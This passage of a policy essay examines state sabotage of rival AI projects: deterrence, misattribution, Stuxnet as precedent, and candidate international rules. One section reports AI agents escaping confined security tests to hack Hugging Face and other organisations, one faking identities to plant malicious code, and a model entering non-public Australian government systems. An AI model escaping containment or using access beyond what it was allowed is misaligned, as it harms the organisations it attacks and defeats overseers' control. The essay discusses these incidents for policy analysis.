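An attacker could claim the sabotage publicly, which would make the threat clear but put the rival's leaders under pressure to retaliate. It could instead tell them privately. Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2017 that covert action can itself send a message, because the other side's intelligence services notice it while the public does not. This is probably the most workable form of deterrence by sabotage, because the rival receives the warning and can still pretend that nothing happened.

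This version also has the least accountability. The two governments would share a secret that they kept from their legislatures and from any customers or patients the sabotage had harmed. Carson argues that this kind of collusion prevents wars, and it may, but the people harmed have no say in whether the collusion is worth it.

Private messages can also mislead. A state might claim to have caused an accident to look formidable, much like Delaney's bluff about hidden faults in a model. A third country could sabotage a project and leave the two main rivals suspecting each other. Iran had only two or three plausible suspects in 2010 and was broadly right about them, but a dozen governments might have reason to slow a leading AI company.

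### Accidents and escaped agents

Large AI training runs often fail. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, and attributed most of them to hardware. Sabotage designed to look like a fault would be hard to distinguish from a real one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 100 large training runs, ten fail by accident and a rival ruins one more. Investigators examine every failure and identify its cause correctly nine times in ten, whether it was an accident or sabotage. On average, they will correctly report 0.9 cases of sabotage and mistake one accident for sabotage, so their reports of sabotage will be right 47 per cent of the time (0.9 / 1.9). Now suppose that governments announce a policy of mutual sabotage, which leads the investigators to assume that rivals ruin five runs in every 100. A finding of sabotage would then make them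 82 per cent sure (4.5 / 5.5). If rivals still ruin only one run, the investigators will be 82 per cent sure of findings that are wrong more than half the time.

AI agents, models that perform computer tasks by themselves, now also carry out attacks that no government ordered. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets, disclosed a security breach. *This one was different from anything we had handled before* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 20 July that an AI agent had carried out the attack. News that the agent was OpenAI's came two days later (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). The agent had escaped from a confined security test onto the internet, according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company believed there had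 been "no malicious intent" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

At the end of July, Anthropic said that its models had also escaped a test and hacked three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). In August, Britain's AI safety laboratory and OpenAI revealed further escapes. According to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026), one agent had faked identities to plant malicious code, the sort of trick investigators associate with spies.

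Of these incidents, the one in Australia came closest to causing a diplomatic problem. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the government's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and had reason to accept that account. China's health ministry might not have accepted a similar account of an intrusion into its own systems, and an intrusion into a Chinese AI laboratory would have looked very much like the start of a sabotage campaign.

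Some experts think the danger of misattribution is overstated. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Shashank Joshi, The Economist's Washington bureau chief, who thinks the United States is unlikely to wrongly blame China for a non-state cyber attack on critical infrastructure. He adds that even if it did, the evidence suggests retaliation tends to stay limited. An unnamed figure in AI policy told the newsletter that if the power grid failed and the cause was unclear, "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion".

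That is a fair reading of how governments have behaved so far. Iran waited until April 2011 to name a country. In the Hugging Face case the culprit became public within days, but OpenAI came forward itself, and a secret government project might not. The hopeful view also assumes that officials have time. The government Arnold describes, which fears that a rival is about to pull ahead for good, has much less patience than one investigating a power cut. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has also warned that rivals could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

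### The US–China incident channel

The two governments have begun to plan for such mistakes. According to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, the escaped agents got onto the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed what Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026) calls a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

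At the summit the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Each published its own version of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. The two texts match closely, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. Commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

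*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups. He thought Beijing had been convinced of the danger partly by an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Without an explanation, such a transfer would look like espionage.

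Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when the agreement came out, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack.

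A channel between governments would work best for accidents that the responsible side wants to admit, such as an escaped AI agent. It would help less with sabotage, because a government that had secretly corrupted a rival's training run would deny it in the same words as an innocent one. The more often states carry out deniable sabotage, the less believable honest denials become. Admissions could be false too. A state caught inside a rival's laboratory might say that one of its companies' agents had got in by accident during a test. That excuse would have sounded absurd in 2010, but several real cases now make it more plausible.

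The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a proposal that would weaken this excuse by requiring human control over any consequential cyberattack. A government that blamed an AI agent for serious damage would then be admitting that it had broken the rule.

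## Precedent and what other states may copy

A government that falsely blamed an escaped AI agent for its own sabotage would be copying the explanation given for real accidents. Governments can also copy earlier sabotage, so premise 4, on accountability and precedent, depends partly on what others have taken from Stuxnet.

An act can set a precedent in four ways, and people who warn about Stuxnet often mix them up:

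- Other attackers copy the technique.
- Other governments copy the justification.
- International law shifts, because it depends partly on what states do and what they let pass in silence.
- The attacker's own agencies grow around the new capability and find more uses for it.

A later attack is evidence for any of these only if Stuxnet helped to bring it about.

### Copying the technique

Langner thought anyone could learn from Stuxnet. Its makers had reached a heavily guarded plant through contractors, who were much easier to infect. They had also exploited features that the manufacturer deliberately built into the controllers. Such features take longer to remove than a programming error takes to fix. Langner expected copiers to attack power stations, substations and chemical works rather than secret plants like Natanz. Many of these likelier targets buy the same equipment from a handful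 of suppliers, so what an attacker learns at one site is useful at the next.

Lewis had already rejected this kind of worry in 2012. He argued that attacks like Stuxnet usually work only once, because software makers fix the flaws that an attack exposes, and that the worm would do nothing if released again. That is true of the Windows flaws, but according to Langner, the company that made the engineering software took two years to fix one weakness and had still not fixed others in late 2013. The ideas in Stuxnet stayed useful for years, even though its code was soon useless.

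Lewis also denied that the ideas were new. A government laboratory in Idaho had already shown that software could physically wreck machinery, in a test that CNN reported in 2007. He estimated that perhaps five countries could mount an attack like Stuxnet in 2012, and that perhaps forty had or were acquiring some military cyber capability.

Fast16 has been dated to about 2005, which strengthens his case because it means that Stuxnet was not the first operation of its kind. *The Customary International Law of Cyberspace* (Brown and Poellet, 2012) repeats a story about a much older one, in which the CIA blew up a Soviet pipeline in 1982 with doctored software, though Rid found little to corroborate it. But other states could not learn from fast16 while it stayed hidden, and hardly anyone outside the operation understood it until 2026. Security companies published analyses of Stuxnet within months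 of its discovery. Its makers had made discovery more likely by releasing versions that spread more aggressively, so they bear some responsibility for what others could learn from it as well as for the attack.

The two blackouts in Ukraine that people most often call Stuxnet's successors have only a weak causal link to it, though the link is slightly stronger for the second. On 23 December 2015 hackers broke into three power companies in western Ukraine and used the operators' own control software to cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. This method owes little to Stuxnet. A year later hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour with code that sent commands directly to the grid's equipment. That is closer to Stuxnet's method, but engineers who knew the grid could have worked it out for themselves. The American indictment of six GRU officers over NotPetya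 also covers both blackouts. Russia had its own motives for the attacks, since it had been fighting Ukraine since 2014 and saboteurs had blown up power lines to Russian-occupied Crimea a month before the first blackout.

Triton, a program that investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, may have been modeled on Stuxnet. It targeted the safety controllers, which shut down a process before it can explode or release poisonous gas. The code seems to have tripped them by mistake, which stopped the plant, and nobody was hurt. Stuxnet's earlier payload had also interfered with a protection system, and researchers had published detailed analyses of it in 2013. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government institute over Triton. Nobody has published evidence that Triton's makers studied Stuxnet, so the link is plausible but unproved. If they did copy it, they showed less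 restraint, because the Saudi system protected people, whereas the one at Natanz kept centrifuges running.

Lindsay doubted that many attackers could follow Stuxnet's example. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters from 2014, he asked where all the major cyberattacks were if attacking was so easy, and said that Stuxnet was the only known one to have damaged physical infrastructure. The Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, on top of its earlier spending on intelligence agencies. Once Iran knew about the worm, security experts around the world gave it help and software fixes for free.

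Few cyberattacks have broken machinery, even now. At the end of 2014, Germany's cybersecurity agency reported that one had damaged a steelworks. In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steelmakers, including Mobarakeh, which Stuxnet had probably infected in 2010. The group released a video that seemed to show molten steel spilling at one of the other two. Many analysts suspect Israel. If they are right, one of the states that built Stuxnet also came closest to repeating it, as we would expect from Lindsay's argument.

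Weaker attackers have chosen easier targets. In November 2023 pro-Iranian hackers broke into equipment that regulated water pressure in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the next month hackers linked to Iran left about 160 Irish households without water for two days. Langner had predicted attacks on poorly protected civilian sites. But these hackers were targeting Israeli-made controllers during the war in Gaza, so Stuxnet was at most a distant influence.

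### Retaliation attributed to Iran

Iran had the strongest reason to retaliate. In August 2012 a program called Shamoon wiped data from tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Around the same time hackers stepped up a campaign against American banks, flooding their websites with so much traffic that customers could not use them. In February 2014 hackers wiped computers at Las Vegas Sands, a casino company. American officials blame Iran for all three, but Iran has denied attacking the banks.

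The best evidence about Iran's motives is a secret memo of April 2013 that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. The NSA wrote the memo, *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, to prepare its director for dealings with its British counterpart. According to the NSA's intercepts, the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and senior Iranian officials knew about them. The NSA gave no such motive for the attack on Aramco. It noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack in April 2012, and that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others".

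The memo does not mention Stuxnet. An article by the Council on Foreign Relations says the NSA linked the attacks on both the banks and Aramco to Stuxnet, which goes further than the NSA did. "Western activities" against the nuclear sector very probably included Stuxnet, but Iranians could also have meant sanctions or the murders of their scientists. So Stuxnet was probably one of several causes of the bank attacks. The attack on Iran's oil industry was a closer model for the Aramco attack.

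The link between Stuxnet and the hack of Las Vegas Sands is weaker still. The hackers probably chose the company because its owner, Sheldon Adelson, had suggested in October 2013 that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning.

Some of the timing also counts against the idea that Sanger's story set off the retaliation. *Forecasting Iranian Government Responses to Cyberattacks* dates the bank attacks to 2011–13. American prosecutors, who charged seven Iranians over the attacks in 2016, put the first in December 2011, six months before the story. One of the seven also got into the control system of a small dam near New York City in 2013. He could not have opened its gate, because workers had disconnected it for maintenance.

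Iran would probably have built a hacking force without Stuxnet. According to the U.S. Army War College, the Revolutionary Guards proposed a cyber army in 2005, at first to deal with opponents at home, and Stuxnet was the catalyst for what followed. The Washington Institute, a think tank, calls the worm's discovery "a second shock" to Iran. A few months later, in November 2010, Iran set up a cyber defence command. Stuxnet probably sped up Iran's preparations and focused more of them on foreign adversaries.

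Sabotage can provoke retaliation, but retaliation is a poor example of precedent because the retaliating state considers the original act wrong, rather than claiming that it was allowed. The harm was also limited. The banks spent tens of millions of dollars, the attack on Sands reportedly cost at least $40 million, and nobody is known to have died. Even if Stuxnet's makers were responsible for all of this harm, it is tiny compared with the harm from the wars of 2025 and 2026.

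### Copying the justification

Lewis accepted that other governments might cite Stuxnet to defend their own attacks, but thought it would be "an excuse, not part of their decision making". No government seems to have done so. Governments that have carried out attacks since Stuxnet mostly deny them, so they cannot easily cite a precedent for them.

Commentators have invoked the precedent more freely. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, compare MAIM to American pre-emption in Iran. Benton's *Time to rewrite the rules on cyberattacks* summarises a commentary on Iranian attacks against industrial controls. The commentary granted that the methods resembled Stuxnet's but argued that Stuxnet had hit only an illicit weapons effort and no civilians. This distinction is sensible, but Iran has always called Natanz civilian, so anyone who relies on the distinction also has to say who decides which programmes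 are illicit.

### Silence and the law

Where no treaty settles a question, international law comes largely from custom, meaning what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. Brown and Poellet, who were lawyers at US Cyber Command, explain that if one state harms another and the victim does not protest, lawyers may take the silence as evidence that the act was lawful, and the evidence grows stronger each time this happens.

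Fidler (2011) noticed that no government had called Stuxnet an illegal use of force, not even Iran, which often accused the United States and Israel of wrongdoing. He thought somebody would have complained if a conventional weapon had done the same damage. He suspected that the big cyber powers wanted room to use such weapons themselves, and that their silence was raising the threshold at which a cyber operation counts as force. Russia's envoy to NATO did say in January 2011 that the worm could have caused a new Chernobyl, and three months later the Iranian general Jalali called for legal action. But Iran did not take the matter to the Security Council as an attack.

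Lawyers disagree about whether an act that nobody admits can change the law. Aronsson-Storrier's *Publicity in International Law-Making* compares several answers. The UN's International Law Commission requires only that other states know about the act, so Stuxnet can count, since it was widely known by late 2010. The International Law Association, a body of legal experts, thinks that a secret act that comes to light probably does not count unless the state tries to justify it legally. Stuxnet probably fails that test because neither the United States nor Israel has defended it in law. Aronsson-Storrier would require both that the public knows about the act and that the state acknowledges it, and Stuxnet does not meet the second requirement.

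Brown and Poellet treat the lack of protest over cyber attacks as a precedent, but they also write that events have "no precedential value" while the attacker is unknown. A post on Leiden Security and Global Affairs argues that states have no opportunity to react to spying that is secret. Secrecy does not excuse Iran's silence, because Iran had known about the worm for months. In an article that Carpenter and Grufman summarise, Gary Brown described specialists' frustration that Iran had "passed up its opportunity to complain". But Iran had non-legal reasons to stay silent, since a formal complaint would have drawn attention to how badly its plant had done.

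What governments have written since then suggests that Fidler's prediction has not come true. Australia's position treats serious physical damage as force, and Iran's armed forces published a position in 2020 under which a cyber operation that causes widespread and serious material damage is force too. (Iran might struggle to fit Stuxnet under the word "widespread", since it damaged only one plant.)

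In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, agreed on a set of voluntary norms at the UN. Under one of them, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks its international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. On 23 December, the same day hackers cut off power in western Ukraine, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

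The norm would not clearly have forbidden Stuxnet, because it covers only conduct that is already unlawful and states decide for themselves what counts as critical infrastructure. A government that thinks its sabotage is legal can therefore say it complies. Stuxnet probably made the UN talks more urgent, but it did not start them. Russia had proposed rules in the late 1990s, and Lewis dates serious discussion of the risks to the 2007 attacks on Estonia.

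### The attacker's own agencies

Langner thought Stuxnet's most significant effects were in Washington and at Fort Meade, where the NSA and Cyber Command have their headquarters. Once the operation was under way, the United States began to invest heavily in offensive cyber forces and set up Cyber Command. The timing is consistent with Langner's view, but Brown and Poellet link the command's creation to a foreign intelligence agency's breach of the US military's classified networks in 2008. Stuxnet may have influenced the command's ambitions more than the decision to create it.

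Nitro Zeus is better evidence that the capability grew. The United States prepared this plan in case the nuclear talks failed and a conflict with Iran followed, and The New York Times and Alex Gibney's documentary *Zero Days* described it in February 2016. American forces would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid, and had placed code in Iranian networks in advance. The United States shelved the plan after the 2015 agreement. The Times also reported a narrower plan to attack the computers at Fordow with a worm, as a follow-up to the operation at Natanz.

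The Fordow plan is the most closely linked to Stuxnet in the record. Nitro Zeus is less closely linked, because armed forces have long planned to black out an enemy's power supply in wartime, and American bombers did it to Iraq in 1991. But Nitro Zeus would have affected Iranian homes and hospitals, whereas Stuxnet's makers had confined the damage to one plant. The 2013 memo, which does not name Nitro Zeus, shows that planning for a crisis with Iran had become routine. In the memo, the NSA described contingency plans that it coordinated with three US military commands and updated as its access to Iranian systems changed.

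An agency that already has the staff and access can offer a president an attack at little extra cost. This strengthens the objection that governments will use a cheap, bloodless weapon more often. Acton (2017) also warned in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions* that cyber weapons "could further lower the threshold" for using force.

### The consistency test

The harm from the precedent Stuxnet set therefore looks real but modest. A precedent for sabotaging AI projects may do much more harm. Few countries enrich uranium, while many have companies or laboratories that train AI models, so a rule permitting such sabotage would give far more governments a reason to attack and far more sites to worry about.

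A government can fairly rely on a reason only if it would accept the same reason from others in the same position. If fear of a rival's AI justifies sabotaging its laboratories, the rival could justify sabotaging American ones in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja concede the main point when they write that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They also say that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves, and quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on what it could achieve. If a bid for dominance through AI can be an act of war, as they argue, then rivals of the United States could cite what American executives have published to justify sabotage.

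An American official might answer that the United States can be trusted with power that its rivals cannot. Lewis relies on something like this, writing that the United States has never used covert force against a democratic nation. Iranians are unlikely to agree, because in 1953 the CIA helped overthrow their prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had come to power through parliament. In any case, rivals cannot verify that American intentions are good, so they have to act on what they can verify.

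A better answer would point to a difference that both sides can see. Iran had promised in a treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Security Council had demanded that it stop enriching uranium. No treaty forbids states from building superintelligence, so the case for sabotage rests on fear, which any government can claim. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even allies would have good reason for grave concern about a recursion, because its makers might lose control of the result, and by that reasoning France could sabotage a laboratory in California.

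The chance of a mistaken attack also rises when several states hold the same right. Suppose five countries can sabotage a laboratory, which is the number Lewis counts as capable of attacks like Stuxnet, and each has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly deciding that a particular harmless project is dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Allies share intelligence and would often make the same mistake, so the real figure would be lower, but still higher than the 10 per cent chance for any one state.

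### Three possible rules

The simplest rule would ban all sabotage of AI facilities in peacetime. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, including enrichment plants, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. They have fought several times since, but neither is known to have attacked a listed site, so rivals can keep to a ban when both have something to lose.

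A ban on attacking AI facilities would be harder to keep. A country that is behind in AI may fear that the ban would protect the leader until its lead became permanent. The ban would also be difficult to police, because a spy who can copy a laboratory's data can often damage it too. States could outlaw the damage and still tolerate the spying, so Lewis went too far in concluding that banning cyber attacks would mean banning espionage, which no state would accept. But a company that found an intruder in its network would not know whether the intruder had come to spy or to do damage.

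Another rule would allow sabotage under tight limits. The attacker would have to show its evidence to other states, try negotiation first, write code that affects only one training run, and afterwards admit the act and compensate any bystanders it harmed. This rule comes closest to the demands of just war theory, and a government could apply it consistently if it accepted that others might attack its own laboratories on the same terms. But the attacker would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, and few states know enough about a rival's systems to write such precise code. If Lindsay is right about who can do this, the rule would mostly permit sabotage by the United States, China and a few others, and everyone else would have reason to resent it. Limits also tend to loosen over time, as they did when Stuxnet's makers let it spread more freely with each known version.

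MAIM relies on openly declared threats, which voters and foreign governments can dispute. Stuxnet's makers never gave them that opportunity. This openness would also make MAIM a much stronger legal precedent than Stuxnet. A state that announced a right to sabotage AI projects, used it and defended it in public would pass even Aronsson-Storrier's test. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably welcome this, since they expect norms to become more accepting of such sabotage as governments understand the danger. But they also say that deterrence does not require anyone to identify the attacker, so a state could declare the threat and still hide its role in an attack.

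The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the rival's bid for dominance, and that the threat is self-defence. Even if they are right about superintelligence, their principle may also apply to other technologies. In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that American missile defences would undo nuclear deterrence. If a state may sabotage any project that could leave it defenceless, the Soviet Union would have been entitled to sabotage the laboratories working on those defences.

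The ban is probably the best of these options, if states treat a breach in a real emergency as something to excuse afterwards rather than permit in advance. Courts sometimes do this when a starving person steals bread. The judge may let the thief go after hearing the reasons, but theft stays illegal. International law has a similar plea of necessity, although lawyers doubt that it can excuse the use of force. This rule would give up some of the deterrence that MAIM is meant to provide. But Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect frightened states to attack whether or not anyone has agreed to MAIM, and under a ban such a state would at least owe the others an explanation.
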